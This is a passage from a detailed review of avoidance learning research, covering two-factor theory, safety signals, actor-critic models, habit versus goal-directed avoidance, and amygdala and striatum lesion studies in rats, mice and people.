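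One standard reply is that the practised rats' fear had declined but not disappeared, and a little fear may be enough to keep a familiar response going. The other, which appears in Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, a companion to a textbook on learning, is that "fear" is best defined as a central state or expectancy, so outward signs such as a drop in pressing are an imperfect measure of it. But if fear is an expectation of shock that need not show in the rest of the animal's behaviour, two-factor theory is hard to tell apart from Seligman and Johnston's theory.

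Clinical experience also suggests that fear and avoidance can vary independently. In exposure therapy, a patient repeatedly faces a feared situation to become less afraid of it. Therapists traditionally kept patients there until their fear had declined, because they thought leaving while still frightened would reinforce escape. Krypotos and colleagues cite studies in which patients improved by similar amounts whether their fear was high or low when the exposure ended.

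### Avoidance without a warning signal

In Mowrer's theory the animal escapes from a signal, so it should not learn avoidance without one. In 1953 Murray Sidman showed that rats could learn to avoid shocks without a signal. He gave them brief, unannounced shocks at regular intervals. Pressing a lever postponed the next shock by a fixed time, so a rat that pressed often enough could avoid shocks altogether, and many rats learned to avoid most of them.

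Defenders of the theory pointed out that time can serve as a warning. If a shock always comes 20 seconds after the last press, the feeling of having waited about 15 seconds predicts a shock, while the feeling of having just pressed predicts a period without one. The rat could become afraid as the seconds pass and relieve its fear by pressing. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the warning signal is inside the rat, where the experimenter can't switch it off.

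Richard Herrnstein and Philip Hineline therefore removed the regular timing in 1966. Their rats received shocks at random moments, about nine times a minute on one schedule. Pressing a lever lowered the rate to about three a minute until the next shock, after which the higher rate resumed. A shock could still come right after a press, and the rat could predict little about the next shock from how long it had waited. Even so, 17 of the 18 rats learned to press. Herrnstein and Hineline concluded that a lower frequency of shocks reinforces avoidance, and that fear was not needed to explain it.

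But less frequent shocks also mean a longer wait for the next one, on average under 7 seconds at nine shocks a minute and 20 seconds at three. A 1976 experiment, whose abstract appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, separated the effect of delay from that of frequency. Pressing a bar brought on a different condition, in which the shocks came after a delay. If the delay was long enough, animals learned to press even when pressing gave them more shocks overall. Animals can therefore learn avoidance without reducing the number of shocks.

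This shows how a revised version of Mowrer's theory could explain the behavior of Herrnstein and Hineline's rats, though it doesn't fully vindicate the original. Every press produces distinctive sensations, such as the movement of the paw and the click of the lever, and a relatively safe period tends to follow. These sensations could come to reduce fear even when there is no separate warning signal for the press to end.

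### Safety signals as reinforcers

Safety signals are stimuli that predict the absence of harm, and they can provide much of the reinforcement that Mowrer attributed to the end of the warning signal. They would explain why avoidance develops even if the warning signal stays on after the response, because the animal's own movement, or the sight of the other compartment, can signal that no shock is coming.

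If this is right, a safety signal should calm the animal, and the animal should work to produce it. Krypotos and colleagues describe evidence for the calming effect from Robert Rescorla and Vincent LoLordo's experiments with dogs. The dogs jumped a barrier when they heard a tone that had preceded shocks, but held back when they heard one that had predicted no shocks.

*Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* (Fisher and Urcelay, 2024) reviews several animal experiments on the second effect. In one, rats learned to avoid shocks by pressing either of two levers, and each successful press produced a five-second sound. The researchers later let the rats choose between the levers, only one of which still produced the sound. The rats preferred that lever, even in a test without shocks.

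In another experiment, rats first learned to turn a wheel to avoid shocks. Separately, they heard a tone that never occurred together with a shock. When the tone followed only fast turning, the rats turned faster than control rats, for which the tone had no consistent relation to shock. When it followed only slow turning, they slowed down more than the controls did. This is particularly good evidence because a signal that simply excited or calmed the rats would have either sped up their turning or slowed it down, but not both.

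Fisher and Urcelay then looked for the same effect in people. Participants saw striped patches on a screen. Patches at one angle preceded an unpleasant picture, which participants could prevent by pressing the space bar at the right time. A successful press produced a safety signal, a coloured shape shown for three seconds. Patches at right angles to the dangerous ones were harmless. In the test, the researchers stopped showing the unpleasant picture without telling participants and introduced two new patches with angles halfway between the dangerous and harmless ones. Pressing during one of the new patches produced the safety signal.

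In the first experiment, with 72 participants, pressing during the other new patch produced nothing, and people pressed more during the patch that produced the safety signal. They might simply have liked seeing something happen when they pressed a key. So in the second experiment, with 55 participants, the other patch produced a shape of a different colour, and the difference in pressing disappeared. In the third, the alternative differed from the safety signal in both colour and shape, and people again pressed more for the safety signal.

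The second result contradicts the prediction, but it has a reasonable explanation. Pigeons that had learned to avoid shocks with a 1,000-hertz tone as their safety signal responded less when the experimenters changed its pitch, which suggests that a safety signal's effect spreads to similar stimuli and weakens as they become less similar. A square of another colour may have been similar enough to work. The last two experiments support this reading of the series. The effect appeared in a laboratory where the unpleasant event was a 95-decibel noise, and again when participants had to choose between the patches by clicking a mouse, a response they had never used to avoid anything.

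Participants in these experiments may have pressed because the shape showed that they had succeeded, so the results don't establish that the signal reduced fear. *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* concludes from a computer simulation of rats that the signal probably acts as a reinforcer and doesn't merely indicate when the usual link between warning and shock is suspended, but the simulation doesn't settle whether the signal reduces fear either.

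Macdonald and colleagues' mouse experiments show where in the brain a successful avoidance might acquire its value. The researchers studied a pathway from the paraventricular thalamus, a small region near the middle of the brain, to the nucleus accumbens, which helps turn the value of an outcome into motivation. As mice learned to avoid, this pathway became more active at the moment they reached safety. The researchers then used light to silence the pathway just after each successful crossing. These mice developed less stable avoidance than controls, and they still avoided less in a later session without silencing.

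In a learning model, this deficit came from a lower value of safety and not from slower learning of the action. This result comes from seven mice with a silenced pathway and eight controls, and the difference in value was only just statistically significant. In a further test that supports the distinction, mice with their heads held still had to run further and further to prevent a puff of air, and those with a silenced pathway gave up sooner. The light used for silencing did not make control mice give up sooner. The mice had already learned the task before this test, so the silencing affected how hard they would work for safety.

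Crossing the hurdle also turned off the warning signal, so safety began just as the signal the mice feared ended. A burst of activity at that moment could reflect relief from fear, the attraction of safety or both. Macdonald and colleagues report that avoidance depended strongly on how reliably crossing prevented the shock, even when its effect on the warning signal stayed the same. Relief at the end of the signal is therefore not the only reinforcer. *The birth, death and resurrection of avoidance*, LeDoux and colleagues' history of this research, recommends replacing the vague idea of fear reduction with specific events in specific circuits, and these experiments are an attempt to do that.

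### Bolles's species-specific defence reactions

Robert Bolles made a more radical objection in 1970. An animal in the wild can't rely on trial and error to learn which response will save it from a predator, because the first error may kill it. Bolles argued that a frightened animal is limited at first to its species-specific defence reactions, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting. If an avoidance response is one of these, the animal needs to learn only that the signal means danger, and the response then appears without any reinforcement.

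Differences in how fast rats learn support this. Rats quickly learn to avoid a shock by running in a wheel, but take much longer to learn to avoid it by rearing up in the wheel. Two-factor theory in its original form predicts no such difference, since both responses end the signal and reduce fear equally well. Bolles thought the slow responses emerge when the shock punishes the rat's natural defences one after another, until the rat tries something else.

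The objection is serious for much of the classic evidence, because researchers most often used running and jumping as the responses. Crossing a box at the sound of a tone may be close to innate flight, no matter how many training trials come before it.

Consequences still matter. Macdonald and colleagues' yoked mice had good reason to fear the signal but did not learn to cross. Bolles could answer that animals without an effective way out tend to freeze. He would find it harder to explain why rats turned a wheel more slowly to produce a safety signal, because slow wheel-turning is not a natural defence. Krypotos and colleagues add that rats learn bar-pressing faster when it gives them access to a safe place than when it only cancels the shock. Some of that advantage may come from being able to run to the safe place, which would fit Bolles's view, but the rats still had to learn to press.

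The theory is also vague about when the restriction applies, because Bolles did not specify how much fear confines an animal to its natural defences. His lasting contribution to the test for instrumental learning is the warning that an animal may have learned little if it masters an avoidance task in a handful of trials with a response that its species uses against predators.

### Two-factor theory as an algorithm

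Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with learning from rewards and penalties, has a method called the actor-critic that closely resembles two-factor theory. It has two parts. The critic learns the value of each situation, meaning how much reward or harm to expect from there on. The actor learns which action to prefer in each situation. A single number, the prediction error, trains them both:

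prediction error = outcome + value of the new situation − value of the old situation

A positive error means that things turned out better than expected. The critic then raises its value for the previous situation, and the actor strengthens its preference for the action the animal just took. A negative error has the opposite effects. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* notes that such models combine elements of two-factor theory and expectation-based theories. The critic does the Pavlovian learning and the actor does the instrumental learning.

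For example, suppose the shock is worth −10 and safety 0. The warning signal starts with a value of 0, and both parts use a learning rate of 0.5, so each changes by half of the prediction error each time. The rat stays put and receives a shock on each of the first three trials, then begins to cross.

| Trial | What happens | Value of warning before | Prediction error | Value of warning after | Preference for crossing after |
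|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays, shock | 0 | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | Stays, shock | −5 | −5 | −7.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Stays, shock | −7.5 | −2.5 | −8.75 | 0 |
| 4 | Crosses, no shock | −8.75 | +8.75 | −4.375 | 4.375 |
| 5 | Crosses, no shock | −4.375 | +4.375 | −2.19 | 6.56 |
| 6 | Crosses, no shock | −2.19 | +2.19 | −1.09 | 7.66 |

On the first trial the rat does not expect the shock, so the error is −10. Half of that error is added to the value of the warning, which falls to −5. On the second trial the rat already expects −5, so a shock of −10 is only 5 worse than expected. By the end of the third trial the value of the warning is −8.75, which is the algorithm's equivalent of fear. The same errors also train the actor, whose preference for staying has fallen to −8.75, so the rat is more likely to try something else.

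The fourth trial resolves the puzzle about avoidance. The rat crosses and nothing happens, so the outcome is 0 and the new situation is worth 0. This is better than the −8.75 the rat expected, so the error is +8.75, as if the rat had received a reward, and it strengthens crossing. On the next crossing the rat expects only −4.375, so the error is half as large.

The last two columns show why fear can fade while avoidance continues. Each successful crossing halves the remaining fear and adds to the preference for crossing, by smaller and smaller amounts. After ten crossings, the value of the warning would be about −0.01 and the preference for crossing about 8.74. The rat would then have almost no fear but would still avoid on nearly every trial, much like the well-practised rats of Kamin, Brimer and Black. In Mowrer's theory, fear is needed to keep the response going, whereas in the algorithm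 it is needed only to build up the preference.

The calculation explains Solomon's dogs just as easily. An animal that crosses every time has the same experience whether the shock is on or off, so switching it off doesn't change the result. If the shock is still on and the rat fails to cross on the seventh trial, the error is −8.91 and the value of the warning drops to −5.55. The rat's fear returns and its next crossing produces a large positive error, so an occasional lapse starts the process again.

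Real animals eventually stop crossing after the shocks have ended, but the rat in the example has no reason to. Adding a small penalty for each response fixes this. *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* gives its simulated rats a penalty of 0.2 for every lever press. With the same penalty for crossing, a rat that always crossed would come to expect −0.2 after the warning. If it stayed put once the shocks had ended, it would get 0, which is slightly better than expected, and this would slightly strengthen staying. After enough such trials, the rat would stop crossing.

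Evidence from the brain supports the division between critic and actor. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, seems to carry something like the prediction error when animals learn about rewards. According to Lloyd and Dayan, drugs that block the D2 type of dopamine receptor leave animals able to learn that a signal predicts a shock but impair their learning of the avoidance response. In another experiment they describe, dopamine in part of the nucleus accumbens increased on trials when animals went on to avoid the shock and decreased on trials when they failed. It also decreased after the signal when the shock was inescapable. Fisher and Urcelay cite a study in which people's ratings of relief after avoiding a shock were particularly high early in training, which fits the shrinking error.

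### What the algorithm leaves unexplained

Dopamine only partly follows the worked example, in which the positive error is largest at the first avoidance and shrinks with practice. Macdonald and colleagues found that dopamine release when mice reached safety grew over several days of training. This increase was only a trend in their first group of mice but was clear in a second. The peak may have been delayed because fear was still building during the early sessions, when the mice were often shocked. The simpler interpretation is that the signal partly represents the value of safety, which stays at 0 in the example.

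When Solomon and colleagues prevented their dogs from jumping, fear that had apparently gone came back. Two-factor theory doesn't explain this either. The rat in the worked example has almost no fear left after ten crossings, so under the theory, closing the doorway should not alarm it. Seligman and Johnston's theory also has difficulty here, because it does not say how expectations produce fear. In Peter Lovibond's later version, an animal that can't make its usual response expects the shock again, and this expectation generates fear.

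An algorithm can imitate this by storing a separate value for each action in each situation. Staying would then keep its value of −8.75 from the third trial, because a rat that always crosses never finds out that staying has become safe. That value would matter again once staying was the only option. This would also explain why a session behind a barrier reduces avoidance even in animals that are no longer afraid, since the session corrects the value of staying.

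Lloyd and Dayan identify two further omissions in actor-critic accounts. The first is that they have largely ignored innate defences, which is similar to Bolles's complaint. The rat in the example has to discover crossing by chance, whereas a real rat starts with strong tendencies to freeze or run, which can help or hinder it. The second is that they leave out the animal's beliefs about control. A rat that has learned from earlier shocks that nothing it does makes any difference may never try crossing, so it never experiences the positive error that could teach it otherwise.

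Putting good and bad outcomes on a single scale may also be a mistake. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* notes that an agent that does this can let later gains cancel out early losses, which is risky if the losses are injuries. In its simulations, agents learn more safely, and still efficiently, with a separate Pavlovian fear memory that has more influence when they are uncertain.

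Finally, the actor stores a preference for crossing but no record of what crossing prevents. The preference of 8.74 would therefore stay the same if the shock became harmless. A response of this kind is a habit, which *The birth, death and resurrection of avoidance* (2016) adds to Mowrer's two factors. But rats and people sometimes avoid less once the shock has become less unpleasant, so at least some avoidance depends on knowing what the response prevents.

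## Telling goal-directed avoidance from habit

Goal-directed avoidance depends on both the outcome's value and the link between the response and the outcome. Outcome devaluation tests for dependence on value by making the outcome less attractive without changing its link to the response. In contingency degradation, which tests for dependence on the link, the outcome keeps its value, but the experimenter also delivers it without the response, so responding makes less difference to whether the animal gets it. Responding should decline in both tests if it is goal-directed and in neither if it is a habit.

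Researchers developed these tests with food. For example, in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained mice to press a lever for a drink flavoured with chocolate or vanilla. In the last stage of training, which lasted two days for some mice and seven for others, a press earned a drink only after a wait that averaged 30 seconds. Before one test, each mouse drank freely for 45 minutes from the flavour it had been earning. Before another, it drank the other flavour, to control for the effect of being full. In each test, the mouse had ten minutes with a lever that delivered nothing. Mice with two days of this training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had been earning, while mice with seven days pressed about as much either way.

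### Why the test gives no feedback

The lever delivered nothing because feedback would have let the mice learn during the test. Suppose a rat has become ill after eating sucrose pellets and now presses a lever that still delivers them. Bad results can weaken a habit too, so if the rat pressed less, nobody could tell whether it had known what pressing would bring or had just found out. Without pellets, an immediate decline has to come from the rat already knowing that pressing brings pellets and that they are now unpleasant.

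Experiments that change the value of an outcome during training have the same limitation. For example, Macdonald and colleagues stimulated the pathway they had silenced in other mice. In their learning model, this raised the value of safety. But the stimulation came just after the mice reached safety, when it could have strengthened either a habit or a goal-directed action.

An avoidance test can't remove feedback completely. Once the shocks are off, a rat that stays put learns that no shock follows. The first few trials are therefore the most informative, because the rat has had little chance to learn this.

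### Devaluing an absence

When a rat crosses in time, the main result is that no shock comes. An experimenter can devalue food by feeding a rat until it no longer wants any, but there is no obvious way to sate a rat on the absence of shock. Sears, Andrade and colleagues (2024) point out in *Devaluation of response-produced safety signals reveals circuits for goal-directed versus habitual avoidance* that the end of the warning signal is just as hard to devalue.

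One solution is to change how bad the shock is. Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues (2014), in *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, describe doing this in earlier work by giving rats shocks under morphine, with no lever present. Sears and colleagues object that no experiment of this kind has shown a drop in avoidance from the start of the test, or that the effect disappears after long training. They add that a milder shock makes the absence of shock less valuable, so the treatment may work by changing the value of safety.

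Sears and colleagues' solution was to mark each successful avoidance with a tone and then devalue the tone. Their rats heard a warning noise for up to 15 seconds. If a rat crossed to the other side of the box during the noise, the noise stopped, no shock came and the tone played for five seconds. The tone became a safety signal, which can reinforce avoidance. The rats had 30 trials a day for either 5 days (moderate training) or 20 days (overtraining). The researchers excluded rats that were avoiding fewer than 70% of the shocks by the fifth day, about one in six, so the results apply only to good avoiders.

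The day after training ended, the rats went into a different box. One group heard the tone 40 times, each time with a shock at the end, so that the safety signal became a threat. A control group received as many tones and shocks, but at separate times. The moderately trained males included a second control group, whose safety signal during avoidance training had been a few seconds of darkness. These rats also had the tone paired with shock. If a frightening experience with any tone were enough to reduce avoidance, they should have avoided less too.

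Back in the first box, the rats heard the warning noise 15 times. Crossing no longer stopped the noise or produced the tone, and no shocks came. In the first three trials, moderately trained males whose safety signal had become a threat crossed less than either control group. They also froze more. The tone never played during this test, so they must have remembered that crossing used to produce it.

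Overtrained males crossed as often and as quickly after the devaluation as without it. They had learned to fear the tone and froze to it even in the box where they had trained, so a failed devaluation does not explain the result. The timing of their crossings had also become more regular, another sign of automatic behaviour. However, the devalued group had only eight rats and the control group seven, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

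### Silencing two parts of the striatum

Sears and colleagues then tested the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps control learned actions. Experiments with food had linked goal-directed action to its posterior dorsomedial part, towards the middle of the brain, and habit to its dorsolateral part, towards the side. The researchers gave neurons in one of these parts an engineered receptor so that an injected drug would silence them. All of these rats were male.

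| Training | Meaning of the tone | Part silenced | Effect on crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Safety | Dorsomedial | Fell |
| 5 days | Safety | Dorsolateral | No clear change |
| 20 days | Safety | Dorsomedial | No clear change |
| 20 days | Safety | Dorsolateral | No clear change |
| 20 days | Shock | Dorsolateral | Fell |

Overtrained rats kept crossing after their dorsolateral striatum was silenced, as long as the tone still signaled safety. Sears and colleagues propose that goal-directed control took over, and that these rats still had a good reason to cross. Rats for which the tone had become a threat had no such reason, so they crossed less once silencing disabled their habit.

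This is better evidence of habit than the lack of a devaluation effect alone. It suggests that overtrained rats still knew what crossing produced, but that the habit kept this knowledge from affecting their behavior. Manusky and colleagues found the same pattern with food. Silencing the dorsolateral striatum made overtrained mice sensitive to devaluation again.

### A null result that looked like habit

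Female rats learned to avoid as well as males, but turning their safety signal into a threat did not reduce their crossing after either 5 or 20 days of training. By the usual rule, their avoidance was a habit almost from the start.

Sears and colleagues measured how much the females froze to the tone in different places. Overtrained females froze for 53% of the tone in the box where it had preceded shocks, but for only 5% in the box where they had learned to avoid and 9% in an unfamiliar open arena. Moderately trained females, tested only in the arena, froze for 14% of the tone. The tone was therefore hardly frightening outside the box where it had preceded shocks. The females may still have valued it as a sign of safety during the avoidance test, so the test could not show whether they were crossing out of habit.

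Sears and colleagues therefore paired the tone with shock in the avoidance box itself. They tried 40 pairings and then 20, but avoidance collapsed even in control females that had received the tones and shocks separately. They then closed the doorway during the pairings. The females crossed more in the later test, but devaluation still made no difference, and the tone frightened them only when the doorway was closed. The best explanation of the original result is still that the tone's new association with shock did not carry over to the avoidance box, but no version of the experiment has shown females avoiding less because safety has lost its value.

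Contingency degradation avoids this problem because it happens in the training box and the tone still signals safety. In this experiment, there was no warning noise, and shocks came every five seconds unless the rat crossed, which produced a brief tone and 30 seconds without shock. Some rats then also received tones without having to cross, each with extra time without shock. Males that received these tones made about half as many avoidance crossings as males that did not. Females also crossed less, and experimenters at two institutes found this independently.

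These results suggest that moderately trained rats of both sexes cross to obtain safety. But the rats still received tones and shocks during the four days of degradation, so they could learn from feedback. Free safety also gives a rat less to avoid, and a safety signal can inhibit responding while it is on. Fernando and colleagues found that when they removed such a signal, rats pressed a lever more during the safe period it had marked. Rats might therefore cross less even if they don't take account of the weaker link between crossing and safety. Sears and colleagues did not test whether overtrained rats ignore free safety, as rats crossing out of habit should.

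An experimenter who finds no effect of devaluation needs to check that the outcome has lost its value under the test conditions. The females' results show why, since fear of the tone in another box was not enough to establish this.

### Conflicting evidence from rats and people

Fernando and colleagues ran this kind of check and still found evidence of habit. Their rats could press a lever at any time to avoid shocks, and each successful press produced a five-second sound that signalled safety. The researchers raised the sound's value, rather than lowering it, by playing it while the rats were on morphine and had no lever to press. Control rats received the morphine and the sound in separate sessions.

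In the later test, the rats received no morphine or shocks. For the first ten minutes, pressing produced no sound, and the two groups pressed at similar rates. When pressing produced the sound again, the rats that had heard it under morphine pressed more. The morphine had therefore made the sound more valuable, but this affected pressing only when the rats heard it. Fernando and colleagues concluded that the sound reinforced a habit and was not the rats' goal.

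This seems to contradict the result for Sears and colleagues' moderately trained males. The procedures differed in the response, the training and whether the safety signal gained or lost value. The lack of a warning signal in Fernando and colleagues' task probably doesn't explain the conflict by itself, because Sears and colleagues' contingency experiment also lacked one. The rats may also have pressed to prevent shocks and not cared much about the sound. Their pressing could then be habitual with respect to the sound but goal-directed with respect to the shock.

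Results from people also suggest that safety does not always maintain avoidance. *Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training as a potential mechanism*, a 2024 study, found that after people made a well-practised avoidance response while the threatening stimulus stayed on, their bodies showed no sign of relief and instead prepared for defence again. An experimenter would learn little about this kind of avoidance by devaluing a safety signal.

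Sallie, Casero and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion*, tested devaluation in people with an online game, the Avoidance Dynamics Task. Participants wore headphones and learned that one picture preceded a scream, another preceded metal scraping on slate, and a third preceded silence. Pressing the correct key within a second prevented the sound. The researchers cut the volume of one of the two sounds to 15%, then tested the participants with no sounds.

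Of the 443 people in the analysis, 237 completely stopped responding to the picture for the quieter sound. On average, participants responded most to the picture for the sound that was still loud, less to the one for the quieter sound, and least to the one for silence. People sometimes press for no good reason, so responses to the picture for the quieter sound count towards habit only to the extent that they outnumber responses to the picture for silence.

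The other 206 participants did not necessarily have a habit. Pressing a key takes almost no effort, and some may have thought it worth preventing even a quiet scream. But people who responded more to the devalued picture tended to report a stronger urge to press and more difficulty holding back, although these correlations were weak. How much people responded to that picture was unrelated to how well they knew which picture went with which sound. Sallie and colleagues did not test people early in training, so they can't say whether anyone's responses had changed from goal-directed to habitual. They note that long training produces habits less reliably in people than in rodents.

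### Habit as a third factor

LeDoux and colleagues revised two-factor theory by adding habit as a third factor. In their version, a goal-directed action replaces freezing, then becomes a habit with long practice.

This addition answers critics who had concluded that avoidance could not be instrumental, because it often continued after the shocks had stopped. LeDoux and Daw reply that many of the animals were overtrained, and that a habit can persist after the shocks stop and still be instrumental. They also suggest that avoidance habits depend on the dorsolateral striatum, as habits formed with food do. Sears and colleagues have since found more direct evidence for such habits and for the role of this area, at least in male rats.

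Habit may not have been the factor missing from Mowrer's theory. LeDoux and Daw treat his instrumental factor as goal-directed, but Sears and colleagues say the older theories concerned links between a stimulus and a response. If reducing fear strengthened such a link, the result would be what is now called a habit. On that reading, the more important addition is goal-directed action, which can stop as soon as safety loses its value.

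In reinforcement learning, habit corresponds to model-free control and goal-directed avoidance to model-based control. The rat in the earlier worked example was model-free, so learning in another box that the shock had become harmless would not change its stored preference for crossing. Only further trials with the warning could change it.

A model-based rat remembers what each response leads to and works out the response's value when it has to choose. Suppose the shock has a value of −10, safety 0 and the effort of crossing −0.2. Staying is worth −10 and crossing −0.2, so the rat crosses. Once it has learned elsewhere that the shock is harmless, staying is worth 0 and crossing is still worth −0.2, so the rat stays at the next warning without another trial in the avoidance box. This flexibility requires more computation at the moment of choice, which is one reason an animal might rely on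 a stored preference in a familiar situation.

However, some habits may form without learning about value. The Transmitter's *Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits* describes a 2025 study of a dopamine signal that reinforces repetition regardless of how good the outcome is. The signal, which the researchers call an action prediction error, depends on how expected the animal's action was. If avoidance can become habitual in this way, a rat might keep crossing mainly because it has often crossed before. According to Technology Networks' *Why do we keep doing things that don't feel rewarding*, the team's next step was to test whether disrupting the signal prevents habits from forming.

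### Positive evidence of habit

Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, object that researchers usually identify a habit by the absence of a change in responding after devaluation. An animal may also respond as before because it is confused or because something has impaired its goal-directed control. Turner and Balleine propose adding a positive test of whether a particular stimulus brings out the specific response that the animal learned in its presence.

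Turner and Balleine gave 20 rats two levers and two signals, a steady light with background noise and a flashing light with clicks. Each signal meant that one of the levers would deliver sucrose pellets. To devalue the pellets for half of the rats, they made those rats ill after eating them. In a test without pellets, these rats pressed about as much as the others, and both groups mostly chose the lever that matched the signal, which they would not have done if they were confused. When the pellets returned, the rats that had been ill pressed less than the others, so the devaluation had worked.

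Choosing the right lever doesn't prove habit by itself, since a rat that wants pellets would choose it too. The evidence is convincing because the rats responded correctly to each signal even though they no longer wanted what the lever delivered.

In a second experiment, one signal was reliable and the other led to pellets on only half of its presentations. Devaluation reduced pressing during the unreliable signal but not during the reliable one. The same rat could therefore have a habit in one situation and a goal-directed action in another after similar amounts of training, which is a reason not to infer habit from the number of training trials alone.

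An avoidance version could use two warning signals, each requiring a different response, with the same safety tone after both. After the tone had become a threat, a rat acting out of habit would still make the correct response to each warning. But Turner and Balleine point out that an experimenter may devalue the wrong feature of an outcome, such as the taste of food when the animal is responding to relieve its hunger. Here too, a rat might dislike the safety tone and still want to prevent the shock.

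### Deliberative avoidance

Outcome devaluation separates goal-directed actions from habits, but it doesn't separate deliberative actions from action–outcome behaviours, because both should decline when the outcome loses its value. Deliberative actions differ in that the animal works out the outcome from indirect knowledge, such as a map of its surroundings or the memory of a particular event. The best test is therefore to put the animal in a new situation where the useful action has never produced the outcome. The animal's first attempt matters most, because after that it has direct experience.

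Sears and colleagues' moderately trained male rats combined what they had learned in one box, that crossing produced the tone, with what they had learned in another, that the tone now preceded a shock. But they had learned the result of crossing by doing it, and only the tone's value had changed. A rat would show deliberation more clearly if it avoided a shock by taking an exit for the first time, having learned from exploring where the exit led.

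Mouse escape provides mixed evidence of deliberation. When a shelter was closed, mice usually froze instead of running to it, apparently without needing to fail at escaping first. But other mice kept taking a detour around a wall that was no longer there. *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum supports global and local evaluation in reward-threat conflict*, a 2026 study, found two dopamine signals in mice that had to balance reward against threat. Dopamine in the ventral striatum tracked the animal's progress towards its current goal, whether a reward or a shelter. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum tracked how close the threat was and which way the mouse was facing relative to it. Removing the dopamine neurons that supply either area impaired avoidance. These results indicate that avoidance can involve heading for a goal as well as reacting to a threat, but an animal may head for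 a familiar shelter without deliberating.

Experiments with rewards provide clearer evidence that the two kinds of goal-directed action differ. Rats with damage to the hippocampus still press a lever less when its outcome loses value, but inactivating the hippocampus impairs planning when a choice leads to its outcome through several steps. LeDoux and Daw predict that deliberative avoidance also depends on the hippocampus.

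In people, researchers can study planning with a two-step task. A first choice usually leads to one situation but occasionally to another, and a second choice in either situation may bring a reward. Suppose someone reaches the less usual situation and is rewarded there. A person who repeats rewarded choices will make the same first choice again, while a person who plans will tend to switch, because the other first choice leads to that situation more often. Sallie and colleagues suggest using versions with unpleasant outcomes to study how people choose between habitual and goal-directed control under threat.

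Such planning need not be conscious. In one kind of experiment, people see two neutral stimuli together and later learn that one of them predicts a reward. They may then prefer the other too, without being able to explain the connection. Planning successfully to avoid harm therefore does not show that a person or animal worked out the plan consciously.

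## Using lesions and silencing to separate freezing from avoidance

A rat that stays put during the warning signal may not have learned to cross, or it may have learned but be unable to cross because it is freezing. Researchers can't tell which by watching its crossings, because the rat fails to avoid the shock either way. They can learn more by damaging or silencing part of the brain and measuring how freezing and crossing each change.

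If damage to one brain area reduces avoidance but not freezing, the area may be part of the mechanism for avoidance, or avoidance may just be more demanding than freezing, so that damage almost anywhere would disrupt it first. The second explanation fails if damage to another area reduces freezing but not avoidance, because avoidance can't be both more and less fragile than freezing. This pair of results, called a double dissociation, indicates that each response depends on something the other doesn't need, though the two may still share parts.

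### Two routes through the amygdala

The amygdala consists of several smaller structures. In the model that LeDoux's group developed, the lateral amygdala learns that the tone predicts the shock and passes this information on by two routes. One runs through the central amygdala to the periaqueductal grey and produces freezing. The other runs through the basal amygdala to the ventral striatum and produces avoidance. Damage to the lateral amygdala should therefore impair both responses, while damage further along one route should impair only the response that route produces.

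In *Lesions of the lateral/basal but not the central nucleus of the amygdala*, Choi and LeDoux (2003) trained rats until they avoided more than 80% of shocks, then operated on them. Rats with damage to the whole amygdala, or to its lateral and basal parts, avoided less well than before. Rats with damage to the central amygdala did as well as controls given sham surgery.

Choi, Cain and LeDoux (2010), in *The role of amygdala nuclei*, found that damaging either the lateral or the basal part of the amygdala alone impaired avoidance. Because the electric current used to make these lesions also destroys nerve fibres passing through the area, they repeated the experiment with a toxin that kills cells but spares those fibres. This also impaired avoidance.

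The pattern is similar when the damage comes before training. Lazaro-Munoz, LeDoux and Cain (2009), in *Acquisition of sidman active avoidance in rats*, used a task without a warning signal, in which rats could prevent shocks by crossing at least once every 30 seconds. Rats with lateral or basal damage avoided less than controls from the third session onwards, while rats with central damage avoided more than controls during the first two sessions.

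Experiments on Pavlovian conditioning provide the freezing half of the dissociation. Lazaro-Munoz, LeDoux and Cain (2010), in *LeDoux Lab 2010 SfN Abstracts*, summarise them as showing that conditioned freezing needs the lateral and central amygdala, but that rats that lose the basal amygdala before training still learn to freeze. Other researchers have found that damaging the basal amygdala after training does reduce freezing.

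| Damaged part | Conditioned freezing | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral amygdala | Reduced | Reduced |
| Central amygdala | Reduced | Unchanged or improved |
| Basal amygdala | Unchanged if damaged before training, reduced if damaged after | Reduced |

The last row complicates the model. An intact rat may use its basal amygdala for freezing as well as avoidance, while a rat without one learns to freeze by another route. The age of the memory also matters. In *Lateral and Basal Amygdala Account for Opposite Behavioral Responses*, rats heard a tone a month after it had preceded shocks, this time in an apparatus where they could move away from it. Damage to the lateral amygdala affected the expression of this old memory differently from the formation of a new one.

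### From the amygdala to the ventral striatum

LeDoux's laboratory later traced the avoidance pathway into the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Nine rats learned to avoid shocks, and nine yoked partners received the same shocks but could not control them. All then heard the warning signal ten times without shocks, and the researchers counted cells containing c-Fos, a protein neurons produce after strong activity. In the shell, the outer part of the accumbens, the average count was 311 in the rats that had learned to avoid and 176 in their partners. The groups did not differ reliably in the core, the inner part.

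High activity in the shell doesn't prove that avoidance needs it, so the researchers silenced the shell with muscimol, a drug that temporarily suppresses neurons. The 13 rats with a silenced shell avoided less than the 13 controls did. They still moved between the compartments as often as controls when no signal was on, so the drug had not made them too sluggish to cross. Silencing the core in six rats had no effect.

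To test whether the shell depends on the basal amygdala, the researchers silenced the basal amygdala on one side of the brain and the shell on the other, which interrupted the route between them in both hemispheres. In a comparison group, they silenced both areas on the same side, which left the route in the other hemisphere intact. Rats with the route interrupted in both hemispheres failed to prevent the shock and had to escape it in about 21 of 30 trials, compared with about six in the comparison group and five in untreated controls. Both silenced groups had the same amount of tissue silenced, so the interrupted route is the best explanation for the difference, although the information could still pass through a third area between the two.

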